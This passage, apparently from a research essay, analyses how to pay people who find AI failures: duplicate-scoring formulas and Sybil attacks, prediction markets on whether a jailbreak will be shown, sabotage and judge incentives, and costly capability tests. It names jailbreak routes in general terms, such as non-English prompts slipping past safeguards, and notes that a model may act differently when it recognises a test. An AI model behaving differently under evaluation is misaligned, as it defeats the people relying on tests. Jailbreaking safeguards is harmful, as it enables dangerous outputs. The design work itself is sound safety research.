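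Code4rena runs contests to find flaws in blockchain software. According to its *Awarding*, sponsors agree not to fix or leak most findings before a contest ends. The exception is critical flaws in software that is already live. If a report meets the conditions for this exception, the sponsor can fix the flaw immediately, and that report is the only one among its duplicates that earns anything.

A shared pot also suits people who dislike risk. Most freelancers would prefer a certain $7,675 to a one-in-three chance of $23,026.

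The LMSR gives nearly the same result as paying the first reporter, if Ana can afford to move the price all the way. By Tuesday the probability is close to 100%, so Ben has nothing left to correct. The sponsor doesn't have to decide whether Ben's jailbreak is the same as Ana's, because the contract depends only on whether somebody has demonstrated one.

Ben can still earn money if Ana can't afford to move the price all the way, or if he resolves a doubt that is holding the price down. Suppose the price has stopped at 90% because traders think the sponsor may not accept Ana's method as universal. If Ben's independent test justifies a price of 97% and he trades it up to that level, he earns $749 when the sponsor accepts the method. A fixed bounty would pay him nothing for this confirmation.

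But in a market, the money goes to the first person to trade, who may not be the first to find or report the jailbreak. If Ana sends in her report on Monday without trading, Ben can take the whole reward by trading on Tuesday.

### False identities in shared pots

Finders can cheat a shared pot by reporting the same failure from several accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If Ana opens a second account and the sponsor doesn't notice, she gets two of the four equal shares, or half the pot instead of a third. A lottery has the same weakness, because each extra account gives her another ticket.

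Contest organisers try to prevent this by reducing the total value of a finding each time someone else reports it. In the formula that Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* gives, each of *n* reports of a finding earns

share of the finding's value = 0.9ⁿ⁻¹/*n*

A serious flaw is worth 5 points before this reduction and a medium one is worth 1. Sherlock has since replaced its contests with a product called Audit Engine, but HackenProof uses the same formula. Code4rena now uses 0.85 instead of 0.9, with 10 points for a serious flaw and 3 for a medium one.

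Sherlock argues that the formula penalises false identities because two reports earn less in total than one. That is true if nobody else has found the flaw. If one honest person has also reported it, a second account reduces the total from 0.90 to 0.81 but raises the cheater's share from half to two-thirds, so the cheater earns 0.54 instead of 0.45.

| Honest rivals | Multiplier | One account | Two accounts | Three accounts |
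|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| None | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| One | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Two | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Two | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Drastic Watermelon (2025) worked out this flaw in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* after wondering during a contest whether to submit a bug twice. The double submission cuts the honest rival's share from 0.45 to 0.27, a bigger loss than the cheater's gain.

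The cheater has to guess whether a rival exists. If there is either one rival or none, a second account is worth opening when the chance of a rival is above 53% under the 0.9 formula, or above 73% with Code4rena's multiplier. If nearly all of Bugcrowd's unpaid valid reports in 2019 were duplicates, at least 64% of valid reports had a rival, so a second account would often have been worth opening under the 0.9 formula. A finder can also estimate the chance of a rival better than this average does, because they know whether they used a common trick or an original one.

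Drastic Watermelon points out that when judges mark duplicates during a contest, a cheater can submit once, learn that two other people have reported the same flaw, and then add two more reports. Under the 0.9 formula, this raises the cheater's score for a 10-point flaw from 2.7 to 3.9.

A lower multiplier would make a second account unprofitable. It has to be 0.75 or lower if there is one rival, and 0.5 or lower to work against any number of rivals. At 0.5, however, three honest finders would each get only about 8% of the finding's value.

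Even the present formulas pay little for honest duplicates. In one of Code4rena's examples, a serious flaw that one person found earns about $4,799, while another that 19 people found earns about $201 in total. Many of the 19 reports receive only partial credit, but each reduces the total as much as a full report would. This is a strange price from the sponsor's point of view, because an attacker could probably also find a flaw that 19 outsiders found during a contest.

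The points then determine each person's share of a fixed pot, which adds another problem when there are few findings. If a contest on one model turns up only one jailbreak, the people who reported it split the whole pot, however many points it has lost. A finder with no rivals then loses nothing by opening a second account, and a finder with one rival raises their share from a half to two-thirds by doing so.

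Contests for AI agents have the same problem. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* describes one in which a serious finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses 1 for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. The agents that found it split the reward equally. If one rival also found it, an operator who secretly enters the same agent twice raises their share of the weight from 7.5 to 9.3. If no rival did, the second copy lowers their share from 16 to 15. The second copy is worth entering if the chance of a rival finding the same failure is above about 35%.

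Drastic Watermelon thinks the practical obstacles to cheating matter more than the formulas. Platforms can demand identity documents, and judges can notice when six reports are written in the same style. A cheater could have a language model rewrite each report, and the article relies on software that detects machine-written text to catch this. That won't help much if honest finders also use language models to write their reports.

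An LMSR needs no such reduction, because splitting a trade doesn't change what it pays. If Ana uses three accounts to move the probability from 10% to 30%, then to 60%, and finally to nearly 100%, she earns $10,986, $6,931 and $5,108. Allowing for rounding, the total is the same $23,026 she would have earned with one account. She also has to put up the same amount of money. This protection disappears if the sponsor gives every account free trading credit, because she can then collect the credit three times.

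### Variants with one root cause

With both bounties and shared pots, the sponsor must decide whether two reports describe the same failure. CodeHawks, another contest platform, treats reports as duplicates if they have the same root cause. Code4rena treats them as duplicates if they identify the same underlying vulnerability, even when they describe different ways to exploit it. For ordinary software, an engineer can usually tell by looking at the faulty code.

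It is much harder to tell whether reports describe the same failure in a language model than in ordinary software. Suppose one person gets a forbidden answer by asking in Welsh, another by asking in Zulu, and a third by encoding the question as numbers. All three methods may work because the developer trained the safeguards mainly on plain English, or the third may work for a different reason. The sponsor can't settle the question by finding a faulty line of code.

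A sponsor could treat the three reports as the same failure if one fix stops all three methods, but the result depends on which fix it tries. A filter for Welsh stops one method, while retraining the safeguards on many languages and encodings may stop them all. A sponsor that makes the broader fix before judging the reports could then pay one reward instead of three. Finders would have good reason to object unless the sponsor had announced this rule beforehand.

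A single LMSR contract on whether any jailbreak appears avoids disputes over who should be paid, but it pays poorly for showing how widely a weakness applies. If one person finds a jailbreak by asking in Welsh and another then shows that the same weakness affects 50 languages, the first person takes the reward and the second earns nothing, although the developer would very much like to know about the other languages.

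Separate contracts have the opposite problem, because the sponsor can end up paying many times for one discovery. If the sponsor opens 20 contracts like the earlier one, each for a different language or encoding, its maximum loss rises from $23,026 to $460,517. A finder who understands the root cause could collect most of this by spending an afternoon translating the same failure into each language or encoding. A combined market would reduce the overpayment, but only for variants the sponsor has listed, and finders will invent others.

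### Paying for a better prediction

A sponsor can avoid counting variants if it pays for a better prediction of when the model fails. *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2011) proposes a way to do this called a Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism. It extends the market scoring rule from a single probability to a predictor, which is a formula or program that makes a prediction for every case it receives.

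Applied to jailbreaks, it would work like this:

1. The sponsor publishes a predictor that takes any prompt and estimates the probability that the model's safeguards will fail on it.
2. A participant proposes a change to the predictor and deposits enough money to cover their largest possible loss.
3. The sponsor publishes the changed predictor, and the next participant can change it again.
4. When the market closes, the sponsor tests the model on held-out data, which are prompts that nobody saw beforehand.
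5. Each participant earns the amount by which their change reduced the prediction error on those prompts, or pays the amount by which they increased it.

The sponsor can measure the error with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose it pays $1,000 per unit of log loss, averaged over the held-out prompts. The original predictor puts the chance of failure at 2% for every prompt. A finder discovers that the safeguards are much weaker in languages other than English and raises the prediction to 40%. The held-out prompts are all in other languages, and 40% of them do get past the safeguards. The finder earns

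$1,000 × [0.40 × ln(0.40/0.02) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.98)] = $904

Later participants start from the corrected prediction of 40%, so what they earn depends on what they add to it.

| What the next participant does | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Reports the same weakness and leaves the prediction at 40% | $0 |
| Exaggerates the weakness and raises the prediction to 60% | −$81 |
| Shows that half the prompts, in rare languages, fail 70% of the time and the other half fail 10% of the time | $205 |

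A new example in Welsh or Zulu earns nothing if the predictor already predicts its failure rate correctly. The third participant in the table also studied a variant of the same failure, but earned $205 for making the predictions more accurate, and nobody had to decide whether the work was a duplicate.

As with an LMSR, intermediate steps don't affect the sponsor's total bill, which depends only on how much better the final predictor is than the original one. Log loss can't fall below zero, and the original predictor's average loss can't exceed ln(1/0.02), or 3.912. The bill therefore can't exceed $3,912, however many variants people report. It would reach that amount only if every held-out prompt got past the safeguards and the final predictor was certain that they would.

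Abernethy and Frongillo show that market makers like the LMSR are special cases of their learning mechanism. They developed it partly in response to the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve the company's film recommendations by 10%. The prize paid nothing for a 9.9% improvement and nothing extra for a 20% one. Second place also earned nothing, so competitors kept their methods secret and few new teams thought it worth trying to catch up. Under the learning mechanism, everyone can build on the latest predictor and earn money for a small improvement.

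The finder in the example needs a deposit of only $491, which they would lose if none of the held-out prompts got past the safeguards. On the earlier jailbreak contract, moving the price to 99% took $44,998. For people who don't want to risk even a small deposit, Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving vouchers to the first participants. The sponsor has to add the vouchers to its maximum cost, and they would give people a reason to open several accounts.

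The rewards in the example are too small to pay for much searching. Suppose a finder needs $40,000 to make the search worthwhile, as in the earlier $2,000 example. The sponsor would have to pay about $44,000 per unit of log loss, which raises its maximum loss to about $173,000. A fixed prize would limit the loss to $40,000. The maximum is higher under the learning mechanism because the sponsor would pay over four times as much as the fixed prize if the safeguards failed on every prompt.

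The mechanism is useful mainly when judging the model's answers is expensive. Otherwise, a sponsor that already has a set of prompts in other languages can run them through the model and measure the failure rate itself. Suppose a developer has a million logged conversations and an expert charges $20 to decide whether the model gave dangerous help in one of them. Checking them all would cost $20 million. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest that participants predict all the results while the organiser checks only a small sample. The developer could have experts judge 1,000 conversations for $20,000. If nobody knows in advance which conversations will be judged, participants have to try to predict all million results correctly.

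The paper gives proofs and examples but no experiment. Its method also requires participants to reveal their changes to everyone else. This works well for improving film recommendations, but revealing a model's failures could help attackers. For example, if a public update showed that the safeguards fail 40% of the time in other languages, attackers would know to try those languages. A developer could limit participation to people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, but then fewer people could build on each other's work.

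### Who chooses the held-out data?

How much a finder earns depends on which held-out prompts the sponsor chooses. The finder earned $904 because every prompt was in a language other than English. If such prompts made up 5% of the set and the predictions for the rest stayed the same, the same discovery would earn $45. Finding a rare but catastrophic failure would earn very little unless the sponsor included more prompts that test for it. Before trading begins, the sponsor should therefore decide how much weight each kind of harm deserves and publish those weights without revealing the prompts.

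Nobody who can trade should choose the prompts or see them in advance. A participant who obtained the list could test each prompt on the model, then change the predictor to give nearly 100% for the prompts that fail and nearly 0% for the others. This would earn $1,577, more than the honest finder's $904, even though the new predictor may be useless on any other prompt.

A participant can also influence which prompts are held out without seeing them. If the sponsor draws these prompts from its users' conversations, someone who has found a weakness in the model's Welsh can send it thousands of Welsh prompts before the draw. Raising the share of affected prompts from 5% to 50% raises the reward from $45 to $452. The sponsor could prevent this by using only conversations from before the market was announced, or by limiting how many prompts come from one account, although participants could get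 around the account limit by using false identities.

The sponsor also has reasons to cheat, since a developer pays less and looks safer if it chooses prompts that its safeguards handle well. Suppose the true failure rate is 40%, but only 5% of the prompts the developer selects get past the safeguards. The finder who correctly predicted 40% then loses $316. Improving the safeguards between the last trade and the test could have the same effect, even if the developer meant well, so the test has to use the version of the model that participants were betting on.

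A safer design would have an outside evaluator assemble a large pool of prompts and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. After trading closes, a public source of random numbers could determine which prompts from the pool are used in the test. Participants would still have to trust the evaluator to keep the pool secret and not to trade through a friend.

The sample also has to be large enough to reward skill more than luck. Abernethy and Frongillo discuss paying on a single case chosen at random, which gives the right incentives on average. With one case, the finder in the example would have a 40% chance of winning $2,996 and a 60% chance of losing $491. With more prompts, the average payment would still be $904, but the standard deviation would fall to about $171 for 100 prompts and about $54 for 1,000.

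Participants in a long contest may not want to wait until the end to be paid. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest testing a random part of the held-out set at intervals, freezing the predictions for those cases and paying for them straight away. The sponsor can't use those prompts again, because everyone has seen the answers. A developer that wanted to pay every week would therefore need new secret prompts every week and someone trustworthy to choose them.

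## Can a participant profit by withholding, causing or suppressing a failure?

An LMSR rewards honesty from someone who trades once and cannot affect the outcome. Finders often meet neither condition. They can hold back part of what they know when they trade today, then trade again next week. They can also affect the outcome, because a contract on whether anyone will demonstrate a jailbreak pays out if a finder demonstrates one. Employees who can weaken a safeguard and reviewers who can reject a report can also affect the outcome.

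### Two flaws that matter only together

Suppose a jailbreak works only if a model has two weaknesses. Each has an independent 50% chance of existing, so a market on whether the jailbreak is possible opens at 25%. Ana has checked for the first weakness and Ben for the second, and neither knows what the other found. The liquidity parameter *b* is $10,000, and the sponsor's engineers settle the question after the market closes.

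Ana has found her weakness. If she trades first and honestly, she raises the price to 50%. She will earn $6,931 if Ben's weakness also exists and lose $4,055 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $1,438. If she lets Ben go first, he either raises the price to 50% or drops it to nearly zero, depending on what he found. In the first case Ana knows that the jailbreak works, and she earns $6,931 without risk by raising the price to nearly 100%. In the second case she loses nothing. Her expected profit from waiting is $3,466, so she should wait, and so should Ben.

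The opposite happens when two people run imperfect tests for the same failure. Suppose the failure has a 50% chance of existing, each test is right 80% of the time, and Ana's test was positive.

| What Ana and Ben know | Ana's expected profit if she trades first | If she trades second |
|---|---|---|
| Results of two tests for one failure | $1,927 | $1,265 |
| Whether each of two necessary weaknesses exists | $1,438 | $3,466 |

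*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) proves that both patterns hold generally. If people's information is independent once the true answer is known, as with the two tests, trading honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium. If their information consists of independent facts that together determine the answer, honest trading is not an equilibrium when someone can trade twice. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that whoever trades second effectively sees both pieces of information.

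Ana can also bluff. Suppose she trades both before and after Ben, and has found that her weakness doesn't exist, so she knows the jailbreak is impossible. She could earn $2,877 by pushing the price to nearly zero. Instead, she could raise it to 50%, as if she had found the weakness, at a cost of $4,055. If Ben has found his weakness, he raises the price further, and Ana then profits by pushing it down to zero.

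Chen and colleagues solve a simplified version of this game in which Ana can only tell the truth or pretend her weakness exists. With these numbers, she bluffs a third of the time when it doesn't exist. Ben knows she might be bluffing, so he stops at 75%. When the bluff succeeds, Ana makes $9,808 and Ben loses $6,931. When Ben has found nothing, she loses the $4,055, so bluffing earns her no more on average than honesty. But bluffing can leave the public price at 75% for a jailbreak that doesn't exist, and a developer watching that price might spend a week looking for it.

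Chen and Waggoner extend these results to a much wider range of information. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you know the others, and complements if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes for predicting rain. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts much alone but rain is likely when they are close together. Traders whose information is substitutes rush to reveal it in every equilibrium, while those whose information is complements wait as long as they can. If the market closes on March 31, Ana and Ben could each withhold half a jailbreak from January until that day.

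These theorems define substitutes and complements strictly, so that the definitions cover partial disclosures as well as complete ones. Plenty of real information will be neither, and then there is always some order of trading in which people don't all rush. Whether two facts are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner prove that there isn't always a rule that a sponsor could choose to make everyone report immediately.

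### Making people report sooner

One remedy is to reduce all payments over time. Chen and colleagues show that with any such discount, two traders with independent information move the price towards what they jointly know, and the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. The sponsor's loss is still capped. But to stop Ana from waiting in the example, the sponsor would have to cut payments by more than 58% between her first and second chances to trade. Someone who finds a jailbreak in the last month and reports it immediately would take the same cut, even though the sponsor needs that jailbreak just as much.

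Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, design markets where people report truthfully without any of these conditions on their information. Their design has a higher worst-case loss, but they show that the increase is no larger than necessary.

Helping Ana and Ben find each other may be simpler. If both weaknesses exist, they can move the price from 25% to nearly 100% together and earn $13,863, the same total they would earn by trading separately. Waiting and bluffing only change how they divide that total. A sponsor could invite confidential reports of partial findings, pay a modest bounty for each, and introduce finders whose results might fit together. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial jailbreaks already do some of this.

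### Betting on a failure and then creating it

Suppose an engineer at the developer raises the price of the earlier jailbreak contract from 10% to 99%, secretly weakens a safeguard, and has a friend demonstrate the resulting failure. The engineer earns $22,925, the same as an honest finder. A training-data supplier could bet that the next model will be found to have trained on a particular test, then secretly add the test's questions to its next delivery.

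Paying more for surprising failures increases the incentive to sabotage. If the contract opens at 1%, a participant can earn up to $46,052 by causing the failure, so the most trusted safeguard is the most profitable to break.

An ordinary bounty can also reward sabotage, since the engineer's friend could report the planted flaw. But a two-sided market, unlike a bounty, also lets outsiders profit when a failure stays hidden. Each share is worth either $1 or nothing, so a trader who changes the outcome in their favor gains $1 for every share they hold.

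| Trade on the jailbreak contract | If the sponsor accepts a jailbreak | If it doesn't | Value of changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder or saboteur raises 10% to 99% | +$22,925 | −$44,998 | $67,923 |
| Sceptic lowers 10% to 1% | −$23,026 | +$953 | $23,979 |
| Reviewer lowers 90% to 50% | −$5,878 | +$16,094 | $21,972 |

The sceptic can win little but lose a lot, and would profit by paying a finder up to $23,979 to keep quiet until the deadline.

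Small markets are unlikely to tempt a well-paid engineer. Someone with a 20% chance of getting caught and $500,000 in salary and legal costs at stake would lose $100,000 on average. But the ceiling of about $375,000 needed for the rarest failure in the earlier search example might tempt them.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, find that a sponsor can pay for forecasts without ever rewarding sabotage, but that in the worst case the cost grows in proportion to the number of participants. For example, suppose nobody may hold more than 13,499 shares, enough to raise the price from 10% to 30%. The sponsor can cancel any gain from sabotage by promising every participant $13,499 if no jailbreak appears. With fifty participants, it would owe $674,950 whenever the safeguards held.

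The promise would also defeat the purpose of the market. A finder who had raised the price from 10% to 30% would end up with $10,986 whether or not they demonstrated the jailbreak, so they would have no financial reason to demonstrate it. The sponsor wants people to reveal existing failures without creating new ones, but a payment that depends only on whether a failure appears is the same for revealing one as for creating one.

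A better precaution is to freeze a copy of the model and its safeguards before trading opens, and to settle the contract on that copy. An employee then can't profit by placing a bet and weakening the safeguard afterwards, although they could still bet on a weakness they had planted before the freeze.

Freezing the model also protects people who give an early warning. If the developer uses the earlier speculator's warning to find the weakness and fixes the only version that counts, no jailbreak appears and the speculator loses $2,513 even though the warning was correct. With a frozen copy, the developer can fix the public model immediately and keep the old version available for testing. Chan (2022) shows that when predictions can influence events, proper scoring rules can reward experts for making predictions that manipulate the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

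If the sponsor uses forecasts to choose between two safeguards, a forecaster also has a reason to steer it towards the one whose performance is easier to predict, even if that one is worse. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* removes this incentive by making forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest. An LMSR is not zero-sum, because the sponsor adds the money that pays for the search.

### When the judge has money at stake

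The sponsor often decides whether a jailbreak counts. If the finder has raised the price from 10% to 99% and nobody else has traded, the sponsor pays $22,925 if it accepts the report and collects $44,998 if it rejects it. Rejecting a valid report is therefore worth $67,923 to the sponsor. With a fixed bounty of $22,925, rejection would save only that amount. If the contract requires verification by the deadline, the sponsor can gain as much by delaying verification as by rejecting the report, so the deadline should apply to the submission date instead.

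Individual reviewers can profit too. Suppose a finder has raised the price to 90% and sent in a report. The reviewer can spend $5,878 on "no" shares, reject the report as too narrow, and make a profit of $16,094.

Having more than one judge doesn't solve this if the judges can trade. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade in turn and then each vote, with the contract paying according to the average vote. Suppose two judges vote on whether a failure is serious, and the LMSR opens at 50% with *b* at $10,000. If the second judge is likely enough to trade, the first moves the price to 80% or 20%, depending on which way they expect the second to lean. At 80%, the second judge does best to push the price to nearly 100% and vote yes, whatever they privately think. The first earns $4,700 and the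 second $2,231, which add up to the most the sponsor can lose.

The first judge stops at 80% to leave the second enough profit. If the price were at 90%, the second would do better by moving it back to 50% and voting no. If the second judge is unlikely to trade, the first has to estimate an honest vote, and the price becomes informative again. The model has only two voters with equal power, so it describes a small panel much better than a large one.

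Traders who manipulate only the price are less of a threat than those who change the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reviews laboratory markets in which other traders anticipated biased orders, and real-world manipulation attempts that moved prices only briefly. But in its own model of people who manipulate the result a contract settles on, ordinary traders lose money to the manipulators and prices in the underlying market become less informative.

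A developer might still want its model to look safe for a few weeks, such as before a launch. Pushing the jailbreak price from 10% to 1% would put $23,026 at risk, a small sum for a large AI company. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites research in which well-funded traders kept prices wrong for meaningful periods. However, the push would also double the most a finder could earn, and the developer would fund the increase.

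### Do bans, limits and outside judges work?

An obvious first step is to ban trading by the developer's staff, contractors, data suppliers and judges. The ban has to name these roles, because a rule against anyone who can influence the outcome would also exclude finders. It loses some information because, as Chakraborty and Das note, a trader's edge sometimes comes from influence over the event. The developer loses little, though, because it can ask its own staff what they know. Enforcement is a harder problem, because an engineer can tell a friend which safeguard to bet against, and the friend's trades will look just like a skilled finder's.

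Position limits reduce the reward for sabotage, but they reduce the finder's reward by the same amount. With a limit of 13,499 shares, neither a saboteur nor a finder can earn more than $10,986 on the jailbreak contract, and the remaining $12,040 goes to whoever trades next. Limits also give people a reason to open extra accounts, which they don't have in an LMSR without limits.

Limits can also distort prices. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, show that a trader with a limited budget moves a yes-or-no price towards their belief and stops partway. With three or more possible outcomes, no smooth market scoring rule guarantees this, and traders with different beliefs can make exactly the same trade. This would affect the earlier contract on how many expert hours it takes to break a safeguard, which had four outcomes. Fortnow and Sami propose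 a modified rule that keeps the sponsor's loss bounded. Traders deposit their budget, and the price moves straight towards their stated belief.

Lowering *b* also makes sabotage less profitable. It makes the market less liquid, and *On the Road to Making Science of "Art"*, by Karimi and Dimitrov, finds that people who aren't neutral about risk report closer to their true beliefs in less liquid markets. But lowering *b* also reduces the reward for searching.

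A one-sided contract prevents outside traders from profiting by suppressing a failure. The sponsor sells only shares that pay out if someone demonstrates a failure, so only the sponsor gains if nobody does. But this has serious disadvantages, because unsuccessful searchers can no longer earn anything from their evidence and sceptics can't correct a rumour that has reduced the finder's reward.

Independent judges are more promising, provided they receive a flat fee and cannot trade. The sponsor can also give up its financial interest in the verdict by depositing its maximum loss with a third party before the market opens. Whatever remains at the end, including money from losing traders, goes to a charity that the sponsor doesn't control. Nobody involved in the decision would then make $67,923 by rejecting a valid report, but the developer may still want to avoid an embarrassing result, and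 a judge who hopes for more work may know that.

For a yes-or-no jailbreak contract, the most sensible combination is probably a frozen model, a ban on insiders and an outside judge. Position limits and one-sided contracts take too much away from honest participants.

### A price jump can warn attackers

A finder who reports a jailbreak through a private bounty tells only the sponsor. In a public market, anyone who sees the probability jump from 10% to 99% can infer that somebody probably has a working method, perhaps before the sponsor has seen it.

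Knowing that a failure exists helps an attacker even without any details. The earlier $2,000 search cost $40,000 per success on average, mainly because the failure probably didn't exist. Once an attacker knows that it does, the average falls to $4,000. If the sponsor runs separate contracts for different languages or types of harm, the contract whose price jumps also shows the attacker where to look.

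Researchers have tried to hide individual trades by adding random noise to the published prices, so that only the sponsor sees the true ones. These markets aim for differential privacy, which means that changing any one person's trade can change the probability of a given price history by at most a fixed factor.

Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, explain why earlier markets of this type could not limit the sponsor's loss. Suppose a share is worth 10 cents, but the noise has raised its price to 14 cents. Anyone who sells one can expect to gain 4 cents without contributing new information. The sponsor adds fresh noise after every trade, which gives the next participant a similar chance to profit, so the total loss grows with the number of participants. Cummings and others proved that no private market of the earlier form can avoid this.

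Frongillo and Waggoner's first remedy is a small fee on every trade. Each participant pays it before the sponsor draws the noise that will hide their trade. The fee covers what others can expect to earn by betting against that noise. With a fee of 5 cents, someone who sold the share at 14 cents would lose a cent. Someone with a working jailbreak could still buy the share at 14 cents, pay the fee and make 81 cents.

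Even with the fee, the ceiling on the sponsor's loss rises with the square of the logarithm of the number of participants, because hiding a trade among more participants takes more noise, and keeping prices accurate despite the noise requires a larger *b*. To stop this growth, Frongillo and Waggoner start with a small market and replace it with a larger one each time enough people have traded. Only a limited number of participants at each stage can profit from real information, and the fees from the others help to pay for the next stage. The ceiling then doesn't depend on how many people take part.

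This ceiling is weaker than an ordinary LMSR's because it limits only the sponsor's average loss across possible noise draws. With an unlucky draw, the sponsor can lose more than the ceiling.

The design is also a poor fit for a lone finder. It limits each trade to a fixed size, such as one share, and hides the trade by keeping its effect on the public price very small. Suppose 1,000 people take part, the published price must stay within 5 cents of the true one with 95% probability, and the privacy factor is about 2.7. By Frongillo and Waggoner's formula for the market with a fee, one share can then move the price by less than a hundredth of a cent. If all 1,000 people bought a share, the price would rise by less than nine cents. The sponsor could make the shares larger so that a finder earned a worthwhile reward, but its maximum loss would grow in proportion.

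With a 5-cent fee, people can count on a profitable trade only if they disagree with the published price by more than 10 cents. If a failure is rare and its contract trades at 2 cents, nobody could earn anything by showing that the failure was even less likely.

A private market might work for a question about which thousands of people each know a little, such as how often a model gives bad medical advice. For a dangerous jailbreak, a market restricted to vetted participants under a non-disclosure agreement makes more sense. Those participants would still learn about the jailbreak from the price, so the sponsor would need to trust them with that knowledge until it had fixed the problem.

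### US market regulation and gambling law

A US sponsor that let the public stake money on whether a model will be jailbroken would probably be offering an event contract, whose value depends on whether a specified event occurs. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such contracts fall under the Commodity Exchange Act when they trade on an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A sponsor that ran a market outside such an exchange would risk violating federal derivatives law or state gambling law.

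Who has the final say over prediction markets is still in dispute. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the agency wants to codify its view that it alone, and not the states, has jurisdiction over them. In August, KPMG (2026) described continuing lawsuits and state enforcement, and possible federal legislation.

Whether a contract is allowed also depends on its subject. Federal law lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, war or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June, the CFTC (2026) proposed a rule on when a contract "involves" an activity. A contract on whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon is much more likely to be prohibited than one on leaked test questions.

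Regulators have also begun to look at insider trading. The CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory in February, after an exchange closed two cases of alleged trading on material non-public information (Mayer Brown, 2026). An employee who bet on a weakness known only inside the company would be an obvious target. Finders who trade on their own research are in a better position, unless they did it under a non-disclosure agreement. But they may not be able to stay anonymous. A new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and the reporting requirements change on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

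Free entry is probably the safest design legally, because gambling laws generally apply to people who pay for a chance to win. Replication Markets worked this way, with people trading points for shares of a prize pool. But participants who can't lose their own money have less reason to be careful, and they can gain by opening several accounts to collect more free points.

Even a legal market can fail politically. Chakraborty and Das recall DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, proposed in the early 2000s, which collapsed after the media caricatured it as "terrorism futures". A contract that pays out when a chatbot helps with a biological weapon would be at least as easy to caricature.

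## How can a dangerous-capability finding be rewarded when proof is costly or unsafe to check?

A dangerous-capability finding can take weeks to check, because the sponsor can't just rerun a prompt as it would for a jailbreak. To check a claim that a model can break into a company's network, the sponsor needs security experts, a realistic test network and enough runs to rule out luck. The sponsor also has to find out what the same experts can do without the model.

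Claims that a model can help someone make biological weapons are even harder to check. Testers have to measure a safe substitute, such as how much the model helps novices with a harmless laboratory procedure, and experts will disagree about how much the result proves. The model's answers may also be too hazardous to show to more than a few people.

### Why a failed test proves little

A tester can show that a capability exists by getting the model to succeed, but a failure may only mean that they didn't push the model hard enough. A model that completes a break-in on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 straight failures, which would cost $29,500 at $500 an attempt. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts, tools and time limits the tester used.

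A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists this as one of three limitations of testing only the final version of a model. The other two are that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company developing the model long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

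A sponsor could avoid testing by settling the contract on the developer's own classification. For example, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" all three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. But a company can treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is. Traders would therefore be forecasting the company's decision, which some of its staff would know in advance.

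Unreliable tests also weaken the incentive in an ordinary LMSR. Suppose a finder is 90% sure that a capability is real, but the sponsor's test confirms a real capability only 70% of the time. The finder's chance of winning is then 63%. If *b* is $10,000 and the price starts at 10%, they can expect to make $8,307 by moving the price to 63%, less than half of the $17,578 they could expect with a perfect test. They also have a 37% chance of losing $8,889, mostly because the test may miss a real capability.

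### How evidence markets pay for evidence

The evidence markets that Hossain and colleagues proposed in June 2026 let people submit evidence, a probability or both. Evidence might be a log of a successful attack or the result of an attempt to replicate one. A quality measure scores everything submitted so far, and the liquidity parameter falls as the score rises.

Suppose someone moves the probability of the actual outcome from *p* to *p′*, and their evidence lowers the liquidity parameter from *b* to *b′*. They receive

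payment = *b′* ln *p′* − *b* ln *p*

Without new evidence, *b′* equals *b* and this is the ordinary LMSR payment. A participant who provides new evidence earns money even without changing the probability, because the logarithm of a probability is negative and a smaller *b* makes the score less negative. The table shows these earnings when the evidence lowers *b* from $10,000 to $8,000.

| Market probability that the capability exists | Payment if it does | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment if the market is right |
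|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,386 | $1,386 | $1,386 |
| 95% | $103 | $5,991 | $397 |
| 99% | $20 | $9,210 | $112 |

The expected payment is the fall in *b* multiplied by the entropy of the market's forecast, so a submitter earns most when the market is most uncertain. The submitter can't lose money, which is an advantage over an ordinary LMSR for an expert who knows something useful but can't afford to bet on it. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a post from Gensyn, where two of the paper's authors work, gives the example of a lawyer who has never placed a bet. She submits a contract clause that one model misreads and another gets right, collects her payment and leaves.

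Paying for evidence doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss. The intermediate terms still cancel, so the sponsor can lose at most the starting value of *b* times ln *n* if the market opens with *n* equally likely outcomes. With two outcomes and *b* starting at $10,000, the maximum loss is $6,931. Each dollar paid for evidence therefore reduces the amount later traders can earn by a dollar.

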